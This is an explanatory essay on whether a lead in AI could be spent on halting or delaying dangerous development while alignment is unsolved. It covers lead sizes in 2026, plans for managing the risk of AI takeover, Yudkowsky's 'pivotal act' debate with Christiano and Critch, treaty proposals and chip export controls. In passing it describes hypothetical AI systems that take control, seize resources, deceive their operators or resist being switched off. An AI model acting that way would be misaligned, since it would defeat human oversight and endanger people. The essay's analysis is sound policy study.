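# Using a lead in AI to halt or delay dangerous development when alignment is unsolved

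## What a lead in AI is, and why its holder might spend it on time

A capability lead in AI is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level, usually given in months. The leader can be a company, a state or a coalition. Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophe have proposed that the leader use its lead to halt or delay dangerous development while alignment is unsolved. The common assumption is that the leader will use it to stay ahead, by selling better products, building better weapons or reaching some decisive level of AI first.

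Their reason is that alignment is unsolved. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty is with these more capable systems. Developers can check the work of a system weaker than themselves and correct it when it goes wrong, but nobody knows how to do that with a superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a policy scenario from an American nonprofit, predicts that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. It does not expect humans to keep effective control if the present race continues.

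The case for using a lead in AI to gain time assumes that dangerous systems are close and that nobody can yet make them safe. Plenty of people reject that premise. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes one of them, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he is unsure where to start with it. On Lee's view, there is no need for extra time.

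A leader can gain time through a halt or a delay. A halt is a stop to the development of AI above some level by everyone able to pursue it. A delay is anything that makes dangerous AI arrive later without stopping it. Everyday usage is looser. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses "slowing down" to cover a general fall in AI funding, a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a stop to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The last of these is a halt if everyone able to do the work joins in. Otherwise, as when a leader stops alone, it is at most a delay.

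### How large the leads are in late 2026

A company's lead over other companies is separate from a state's lead over other states, and at the end of 2026 the two differ a good deal in size.

If any American company has a lead in AI over the others, it is a matter of weeks. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index with 58 points, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, took first place with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In late November Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. A week after that, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on another of Artificial Analysis' scales.

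Some of this movement is noise, and some of it comes from the choice of test. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored it level with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index, and the two models were then seven points apart. Argon also showed that outsiders can infer little from a long gap between a company's releases. Google had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash class, then raised its score by 23 points with one model.

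The usual measure of the United States' lead over China is how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. Open-weight models are those whose makers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download and run them, and the strongest are Chinese. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release.

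Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports for the same group that the lag is six to seven months on hacking and other cyber skills alone. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. This is consistent with the suspicion that open-weight models do better on questions that are already public, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the new index also contains different and harder tasks.

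Three to seven months is a fair estimate from these figures, with two reservations. The first is that the figures all compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an open-weight comparison would also miss any better models that a Chinese developer has kept private. The lead that matters for safety is between the best systems inside each organisation, and probably not even the leader has a good estimate of it.

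The other reservation is that a lag measures how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, whereas a capability lead is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the rival takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress. A rival could close the gap in days by stealing the leader's weights, or might need much longer than the leader did if it is short of chips.

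### Five years of work and six months of lead

Researchers use "burning a lead" to mean slowing down alone to work on safety, for at most as long as the lead lasts. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and making the next generation of systems safe takes five years of research. If the company stops at its present level and puts everyone to work on safety, it will have done a tenth of the research when the rival catches up. If the rival then builds the next generation, the world faces the same danger six months later than it otherwise would have, and from a developer that may care less about it.

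The example is optimistic, because the company probably cannot use all six months. The 2026 *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap*, which restates ideas of the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months and a leadership willing to sacrifice a lot for safety. Even this company should use most of its lead but keep some back, because it will need a margin when it resumes development. Despite these favourable assumptions, Greenblatt and Larsen think the most likely result is arguably still that AI systems with goals of their own take control.

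In another respect the example is too pessimistic, because the five years of safety research might take less time if AI systems do much of it. To finish in six months, the research would have to go ten times faster, and people would still have to be able to tell good results from bad ones. Nobody has shown whether this is possible.

A leader in this position has three options. It can find a solution that takes only six months. It can drop out and let others pass. Or it can gain time beyond the lead itself, by using its temporary advantage to change what its rivals are able or willing to do. The third option is available only while the company is ahead. If it has used four of its six months, it has only two months of advantage left to bargain with, and it has none once the rival catches up.

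Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in the tenth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem that safety work takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. If there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by restraining AI development, he argues, then refusing all restraint amounts to planning to die in those scenarios. He thinks opponents of slowing down tend to dodge this point. He then distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together.

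Burning a lead and dropping out both belong to the first kind. An actor that drops out slows or stops even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several motives. The actor may judge that the risk of pressing on is too high, or that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable even if someone else will do it anyway. It may hope to reduce the competitive pressure slightly. It may also want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow, without expecting them to. After dropping out, it can still do and publish safety research, with more resources for that than before.

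The great advantage of acting alone is that a single cautious company can do it without a treaty or inspectors, and without putting anyone in charge of everyone else's AI. But a company that burns its lead gains only as much time as it was ahead, which may be very little if everyone is racing, including those who race in order to have a lead to burn. A company that drops out leaves the danger with those who stay in. The safety research is the main consolation, but Greenblatt and Larsen doubt whether competitors would put it to good use. They also warn that a company has a selfish interest in believing that competitors wouldn't.

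This is the reason for collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or some other pressure between them. The difference between a company's lead and a state's lead matters here. Suppose an American company is three weeks ahead of its closest American competitor and five months ahead of the closest Chinese one. Alone, it can delay for three weeks before losing its lead. If American law slows all American developers together, the country can delay for five months. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about such domestic regulation, since getting private actors to coordinate is an ordinary job of a state. He thinks international restraint is by far the hardest case. States have no government above them, and he is not sure that anyone should want one, because collective restraint tends to concentrate power over AI in whoever runs it.

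### How much time each kind of restraint yields

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, attaches numbers to these possibilities. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and he arranges five plans by how much political will each one requires:

- Plan A rests on strong international cooperation. It gives about ten years for safety work, during which AI capability rises slowly and under control.
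- Under Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years and devotes it to safety.
- In Plan C a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. It tries to reach the point where it can hand the work over to AI systems, quickly and perhaps in a "janky" way.
- Plan D is for a company whose leadership will hardly slow down at all, so that a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
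- Plan E describes a world in which almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, and the main task is to create the political will for something better.

Only Plan A covers the five years of the example. Under Plan B, safety research would have to go about 1.7 to 5 times faster than assumed, and under Plan C about 7 to 30 times faster. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, and time can't explain the whole difference, since a world with the will for Plan A would presumably be more careful in other ways too. Despite the lower risk under Plan A, he concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leadership of AI companies.

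*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote for the AI Futures Project, compares a similar set of options and recommends the international one, a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. The plans' letters have changed slightly, and Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI programme to widen the American lead. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how long takeoff would last under each plan, from AI that can take over programming to AI that could take over the world. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) tabulates his estimates. Takeoff would last about one year in a near-full-speed race, about 1.1 years if the leading company gives up some of its lead, about 1.5 with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, two or three with sabotage, and about six with the international deal.

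On those figures, a company that uses up part of its lead adds roughly five weeks to a one-year race. Lifland has very little confidence in the precise numbers, and five weeks is well below Greenblatt's two to nine months. But both sets of estimates rank the cases in the same order and show a large gap between what one company can do alone and what governments can do together. *AI 2040* also doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead or would slow down on its own, although Anthropic has promised to delay when it is ahead.

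There are five main proposals for getting more from a lead than burning it would give. The leader could use powerful AI for a pivotal act, a single action that durably prevents others from building catastrophic AI. It could try to lengthen the lead through denial, which means preventing a rival from having chips, model weights, methods or working data centres. If it expects to lose the lead anyway, it could trade it for an agreed pause, a halt or slowdown that the main rivals accept and can check. It could release only narrow systems, which do a bounded task or answer questions, and withhold general agents, which combine broad competence with the ability to pursue goals on their own. Finally, it could use what it learns first at the frontier to convince everyone else that the danger is real, in the hope that they will choose to stop.

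## Forcing a halt with one decisive act

A company with a six-month lead cannot do five years of safety research before its rivals catch up, but while it is still ahead, it might be able to use its AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. This is called a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Much of the published debate took place in 2021 and 2022.

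### What counts as pivotal

The standard definition is wider than that. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a wiki about alignment, applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Before late 2021 the term also covered disasters, such as an AI destroying the world. This made it awkward to ask how hard pivotal acts are, because destroying the world is presumably much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, a colleague rewrote the entry to match how people already used the term, and gave disasters the separate name "existential catastrophes".

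Arbital's entry uses a deck of cards to explain its high bar for a pivotal act. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well for humanity and black if they don't, and cards are dealt until an ace appears. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by 1% is not, nor is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that would still be welcome. The entry also lists other achievements that fall short, including curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

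Some acts count as pivotal without stopping anybody. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so a six-month lead would give each copy 5,000 years to work on alignment. The copies might still fail, but their chances would be far better than those of fifty people in an ordinary race. In arguments about strategy, though, "pivotal act" usually refers only to acts that durably stop everyone else. A reader commenting on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* distinguishes two ways to do this, taking control of the world forever and merely keeping any other AI from doing so, and thinks the second might be much easier.

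It is less clear how long the prevention has to last. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays powerful AI by a few years or decades. But the value of a delay depends on how soon lethal AI is expected and how long alignment will take to solve. Suppose that destroying every chip factory on Earth would set AI back by ten years. Someone who expects lethal AI in six months to two years would then have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, which could change the odds a great deal. If alignment will take a century, the same delay would only postpone the catastrophe by ten years.

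### The argument for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky gave much of the argument in September 2021, in a long online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) puts it more bluntly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human competence.) It runs as follows:

1. Soon after one group is able to build AI that could kill everyone, several others will be able to as well.
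2. If the first group holds back, that does not stop the others.
3. Persuasion and regulation will be too slow or too weak to stop them.
4. The first group must therefore use its AI to stop them, while there are still few of them.
5. This is not hopeless, because aligning an AI for one limited task is easier than aligning it in general.

In the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky says that in the best case there will be a period of three months to two years when very few groups have such AI. *AGI Ruin* says that two years after the first group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.

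His usual example of a pivotal act is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He doesn't recommend it, because the machines would have to find chips across the whole planet without damaging anything else, which makes it needlessly hard to align an AI for the task. He chose the example because it requires an AI about as powerful as a real pivotal act would, or slightly more, and because it is about as far outside respectable politics as any act that would work. When people are outraged, he can truthfully answer that he has no plan to do it. He told Ngo that he had in mind another act for which an AI would be easier to align, but he didn't name it. The proposal is therefore hard to assess, since critics can examine only this example.

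He is much more certain that no weak act would be enough. By a weak act he means one that an AI could perform while being "passively safe", or too limited to do serious harm whatever its goals. The rivals don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If ordinary human ability were enough, somebody could stop them today. So the leader needs an AI that can find and carry out a plan its makers could not have found, and an AI that capable would not be passively safe. His example of a weak act is using a chatbot to improve public debate, which would not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

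This reasoning fits companies better than states. A government can use a court order and police to shut down a data centre, which a rival company cannot do. Governments don't do this to AI companies now because they don't want to, and that could change. When Yudkowsky told Ngo that no decisive act seemed to be within human power, he was judging politics as well as technology.

### How well the premises hold

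The claim that several groups will reach this capability in quick succession looks strong, because leads in late 2026 are near or below the short end of Yudkowsky's best case. But short leads also make the act harder to carry out. The leader has to build the AI, align it well enough for the task and complete the task before a rival can defend itself or do the same. The few weeks that separate American companies are almost certainly not enough.

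Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubts that any group will get so far ahead of the others. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI will improve gradually. He expects that before one system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, somewhat weaker systems will have either transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways". If so, the leader's opponents, including governments, would also have strong AI.

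One group's restraint clearly doesn't stop the rest. Yudkowsky thinks that even if all the powerful actors held back, they would only postpone the danger, because cheaper chips and better methods would let weaker and weaker groups build lethal AI unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. A leader can do more than hold back. Christiano mentions using aligned AI to speed up alignment research, to demonstrate the risk convincingly, and to use up the "free energy" on which a hostile AI might otherwise grow, presumably the easy gains in money, computing power and poorly defended systems. None of these has to be decisive, because each makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely.

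Whether a halt is necessary depends on the balance between attack and defence. If a single unaligned AI can kill everyone despite the efforts of many aligned ones, then someone has to stop every project. If the aligned ones can generally contain it, the leader can let other projects continue and concentrate on protection. Yudkowsky assumes that they can't contain it, and if he is wrong, much of the case for a pivotal act fails.

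Christiano treats the premise about persuasion as a comparison between two long shots. He agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would need international coordination of a kind that has often failed. But on Yudkowsky's view, building an AI strong enough for a pivotal act will almost certainly kill everyone, so a political effort with a 5% chance of success would be the better bet. Christiano thinks preferring the technological route would take extreme confidence that politics will fail, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident. This seems right, but it shows only that the act is a poor first choice. A leader for whom politics had already failed would be in a different position.

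### An AI strong enough to stop everyone

The most serious difficulty is that the plan looks circular for a leader who doesn't know how to align its AI. An AI that can stop every rival on Earth against their will can also take power for itself. If its makers can build it to do only what they ask, they seem to have solved alignment already. If they can't, switching it on would cause the catastrophe they meant to prevent.

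Yudkowsky himself makes most of the points behind this objection. He compares an AI working on a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its designers have built in the properties that keep it stable. He also doubts that developers could leave out the AI's dangerous abilities. A system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue cars, because the skills are nearly the same. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. They also can't practise the real task, because the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs.

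Proponents reply that alignment comes in degrees, and that the act needs much less of it than a good long-term future does. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present biotechnology, so the AI must be very powerful. To do "nothing else", it must not seize resources, deceive its operators or resist being switched off, but it needs no theory of what is good for humanity. The other extreme is an AI that carries out what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought more clearly, a target Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. MIRI hoped to achieve the first kind of alignment, use it to end the period in which anyone could destroy the world, and then take as long as necessary to achieve the second.

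Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why aligning an AI to do a limited task might be easier than aligning one with open-ended goals. A task-directed AI can check with its users before and during the work. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas an AI with open-ended goals always has a use for more. The task has an end, after which further effort gains nothing. It's also probably simpler to describe one job and its forbidden side effects than everything people value. Still, the entry says these advantages might only reduce the problem "from 'impossibly difficult' to 'insanely difficult'".

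In the discussion under that entry, Christiano was sceptical. He thought that an AI that must ask people about every longer-term decision would be at a severe disadvantage against one that need not ask, and that the restriction added little safety. He also saw little hope of defining harm without predicting what users would object to, which would require the AI to understand people rather well. The limited design was supposed to avoid this requirement, among others. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could try to avoid affecting anything it didn't have to, and report any large effects for checking. He expected this to be much easier than learning the whole of human value, though still not easy, but neither of them had a working design.

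Ngo suggested a different task, which was for the AI to do alignment research faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also asked whether an AI could become superhuman at mathematics without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule out a fairly shallow system that could prove one very hard theorem, and said that if proving theorems could save the world, he would drop everything else to pursue it. Events since then favour Ngo on mathematics, as AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems without trying to take over, but nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop a rival laboratory.

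The plan is not logically circular, because a developer might learn to do the strawberry task safely long before it could trust an AI with the future. Yudkowsky's safety standard is also lower than his reputation suggests. He would accept an AI for the act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But nobody can meet even this standard with any confidence, and in *AGI Ruin* he did not think researchers were on course to meet it. A leader would therefore have to solve part of alignment before it had an AI it could use for a pivotal act.

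### Critch's objections and the pivotal process

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a company's intention to use an AI to force a halt does harm years before the company acts. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) describes an organisation that plans to shut down all its competitors by hacking, destroying their hardware, running mass media campaigns or making threats. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated something like this, but he found no support for it among the leading AI companies.

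To carry out the plan, the company must hire people who are prepared to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Such people are hard to work with and hard to trust. As the team grows, members begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan, and the head of the company must worry about who might leave with a copy of the AI and use it for their own idea of the greater good. Staff also move between companies, so competitors learn of the plan. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, and become more willing to take risks to finish first. Once the tool is ready, the team will feel pressure to use it quickly, before someone shuts them down.

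*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models the effect on racing as a game between two equally capable developers, each of which decides whether to race. Both value the status quo at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. Suppose racing has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and otherwise the winner gets 1 and the other developer gets 0.5. If the first safe AI immediately takes control of all other development, the world runs the 30% risk only once, however many developers race. When a rival is already racing, staying out is worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05. Joining gives each side an even chance of winning, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.225.

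Without the pivotal act, both developers finish their systems and the world runs the risk twice. The chance of survival falls to 49%, and joining in is worth 0.49 × 0.75 − 0.51, or about −0.14, which is worse than staying out. The numbers are invented, and real developers who race would probably also cut corners, which would raise the 30%. But the example shows how a credible plan to stop everyone else can draw a competitor into the race, because it removes the second risk, which was the reason to stay out.

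Critch accepts that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build a lethal AI, but he denies that the first developer must therefore be the one to stop them. Well before that developer has AI strong enough for a pivotal act, it will have AI that can do alarming things. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed AI could do them, and those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch even favours developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, so long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to build them.

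Critch offers an alternative to the single act in a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A pivotal process is a series of steps by many actors that reaches the same result without any one of them imposing it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution forced it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch doesn't promise that a process will succeed, but he expects it to be safer than a single act, because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier, because it provokes less alarm.

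Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds gentle only because it is vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to a country that refused, who would control the weapons, and whether the plan came with a global dictatorship. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". In another exchange, he advised Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its danger is much easier to understand than that of AI and there is far less money in it, yet the world still has no general ban.

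Other readers also objected on technical grounds that a system able to recognise a rogue AI among billions of machines has to be complicated, and complicated software is usually hackable, perhaps most of all by the kind of AI it is meant to detect. Critch had set aside the question of whether his example would make the world safe.

Critch argues persuasively that a private laboratory that openly plans to disable everyone else's hardware makes enemies of the people whose cooperation it would need if the plan failed. He doesn't show that the process he favors is more likely to work, though, because he lists the drawbacks of acting alone without estimating the chance that many governments will act together. Yudkowsky is right that any effective ban has force behind it, but states that have agreed on a rule are in a better position to enforce it than a company that has told nobody. One can accept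 all of Critch's warnings against setting out to perform a pivotal act and still think that a careful group that unexpectedly found itself able to perform one should consider it.

### What stops people from rebuilding the chips

If the nanomachines worked and melted every GPU on Earth overnight, the factories and engineers would remain. If the machines destroyed the factories too, people could build new ones in a matter of years. In the meantime, they could train AI more slowly on ordinary processors, or design a chip that the machines fail to recognise. Every government would also have a reason to want powerful AI of its own and to arrest the people responsible.

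Melting the chips once is not pivotal, because someone has to keep them from coming back, either with machines that stay in place for decades and adapt to every evasion, or with inspectors and police. Either way, the team behind the act ends up governing a large part of human activity or has to persuade existing governments to do it. Christiano similarly argues that a laboratory that can take away the world's computers can also dictate a new world order, and that states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. Yudkowsky has conceded that he cannot see how a group would realistically get into this position, even with an aligned AI.

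Ruling is also a different job from acting once. Arbital warns that an AI that follows orders creates a moral hazard, because its users will be tempted to use it for other things as long as they have it, even if they built it to stop other AI projects. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* adds that removing all pressure from rivals still leaves any pressure from inside the group. If some members want to build the next, more ambitious AI as soon as possible, the halt lasts only until they persuade the rest.

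### A test for the other uses of a lead

The example of melting the chips suggests asking, of any use of a lead, whether the danger returns once the lead is gone. It does return if the leader only uses its lead to pause, because a rival catches up and builds what the leader declined to build. A temporary delay is still enough if it lasts until alignment is solved, so a measure that only delays the danger has to be judged by how many months it gains. A measure that keeps the danger from returning can protect people for as long as the conditions it depends on hold.

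Denying a rival the inputs it needs normally fails to force a halt that outlasts the leader's advantage. A rival cut off from foreign chips has a strong incentive to learn to make its own, and algorithmic progress lets it do more each year with the chips it has. Denial could work if the rival could never replace what it was denied. It could also work if the leader kept its advantage indefinitely, but then the halt would still depend on that advantage.

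A safe narrow system is also not enough by itself. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe too, but that building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world when it catches up. A narrow system helps only if it produces something that outlasts the lead. For example, it might make a ban easier to enforce, or solve enough of alignment that the next general agent is safe no matter who builds it.

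An agreed pause can pass, because a rival that has accepted it may have reasons to keep to it even if it is no longer behind. The rival must believe that the danger is real or that it would be caught and punished for cheating, and it must be able to check that others comply. The pause also has to cover more than today's leading developers, or cheaper chips and better methods will eventually allow someone who never signed to develop dangerous AI. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown, AI companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That plan slows the approach to superintelligence without ruling it out, so it passes only if alignment is solved by the time the slowdown ends.

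One advantage of showing others the danger is that they will still know about it after a rival catches up. If the rival's leaders are convinced, they may stop for their own sake. But alarm fades, and demonstrating what AI can do also gives others a reason to build it. For the halt to last, the demonstration has to lead to laws, inspections or an agreement before people lose interest.

### The turn to a treaty

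MIRI itself now calls for an international agreement to halt superintelligence development worldwide, instead of a decisive act, and has drafted a treaty for it. The aim is still that nobody builds a lethal AI, but states would enforce this with means they already have. This avoids the circle, since inspectors can count chips without an aligned AI. It also comes close to Critch's view of who should act, although Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse now applies to MIRI's own proposal. In 2021, Yudkowsky could see no act within human power that would be enough. A treaty is such an act if states can be brought to sign it, and MIRI's change of course makes sense if solving alignment now looks even less likely than getting them to sign.

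The older idea of a pivotal act has not disappeared. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt one before AI capable of rapid self-improvement spreads, even if the attempt is risky. It argues that such AI will probably follow orders, and that the people giving the orders like power and prefer their own values. This forecast is based on incentives and doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks the act is wise.

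In a milder version from 2025, an aligned superintelligence would demonstrate how quickly it can gain power without harming anyone, explain the danger, and then switch itself off, leaving humanity to decide on regulation. This answers the complaint about dictatorship, but it requires an aligned superintelligence whose makers really would turn it off. The outcome would then depend on whether people were convinced. Another version would increase human intelligence instead of stopping machines. Arbital has long counted a large enough increase as pivotal, and a May 2026 post on using brain-computer interfaces for this purpose, *BCI Cognition Enhancement Can Reduce X-Risk*, again linked to the term. Enhancement doesn't require anyone to align a powerful AI first, but it seems unlikely to arrive within a lead of a few months.

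## Holding rivals back with export controls, security and threats

Holding rivals back rarely produces a halt that outlasts the leader's advantage, but it can extend that advantage, which makes it easier for the leader to stop. If the closest Chinese developer needs five months to reach the current American level, halving its speed would make that ten. The Americans could gain those extra five months without a treaty, an aligned AI or China's consent, and spend them on safety research.

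For the most part, only states can hold rivals back. A company can keep its own weights and methods secret, but it can't stop a competitor from buying chips. Even a state would start with a lead of only a few months. To stretch a five-month lead to five years, it would have to slow China's AI development to a twelfth of its speed.

Still, AI is easier to obstruct than most technologies. Carlsmith points out that frontier research and training depend on large amounts of computing power from one specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain AI a lot of leverage.

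### Guarding weights and outputs

The least coercive way for the leader to hold rivals back is to protect its own technology, because otherwise a rival can steal the weights of the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, judged security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and thought that well-resourced states could obtain their secrets. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a shortage of chips might still keep China from competing even if it had the same models, presumably because it also needs chips to run them. Better security threatens nobody, and its main drawback is that it slows down the leader's own researchers.

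A rival can also copy a model without stealing it, by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers, which developers call distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer can close such accounts, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or refuse customers it cannot identify. None of these measures fully prevents distillation while the model is on sale to the public, and keeping the model off the market would cost the leader the revenue that pays for its lead.

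### What chip controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed which chips are banned several times. The clearest effect has been on how much computing power China has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% was in China. Part of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more. Chinese factories were making too few chips to close it soon. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

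Smugglers supplied some of the difference. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the central estimate is right, smuggling brought in almost as many chips as Huawei could make in 2025, and mostly better ones, but at the low end of the range it added very little to China's supply.

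Export controls seem to have affected the quality of Chinese models much less than the number of chips China has. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language modelling about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the computing power would be about 19 months behind if it had to make up the whole difference through better methods. The actual lag in 2026 is about three to seven months. This comparison is crude, since a national total is a poor guide to how many chips go into one model, but it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for most of their disadvantage in computing power. Distillation, smuggling, published research and concentrating scarce chips on a few models could all contribute.

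They also got more out of each chip. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly a tenth of what Meta had reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 did as well or better on most tests. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. So the controls did hurt DeepSeek, and they may also have led it to use chips more efficiently, although every developer has reason to want cheaper training.

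Chinese companies that couldn't buy top Nvidia processors could legally rent time on them in foreign data centres, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), it restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule came into force on 19 November, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports.

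Sellers now also need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) describes deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre company under investigation since 2024, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

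Other parts of the same government have pushed in the opposite direction. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the newest, more quickly. The licensed chips were still not being shipped in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" among the policies he wants. There is a good argument for either choice over the present mixture, because leaky controls give China almost the full incentive to build its own chip industry while withholding only some of the chips.

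The usual objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Huawei is already trying to catch up with Nvidia, and once China can supply itself, these controls would permanently stop working. Whether that matters depends on timing. If dangerous systems are two years away and Chinese self-sufficiency is eight, the leader loses little by encouraging it. But if alignment takes fifteen years, the leader will have lost its best means of holding China back while it still needs it.

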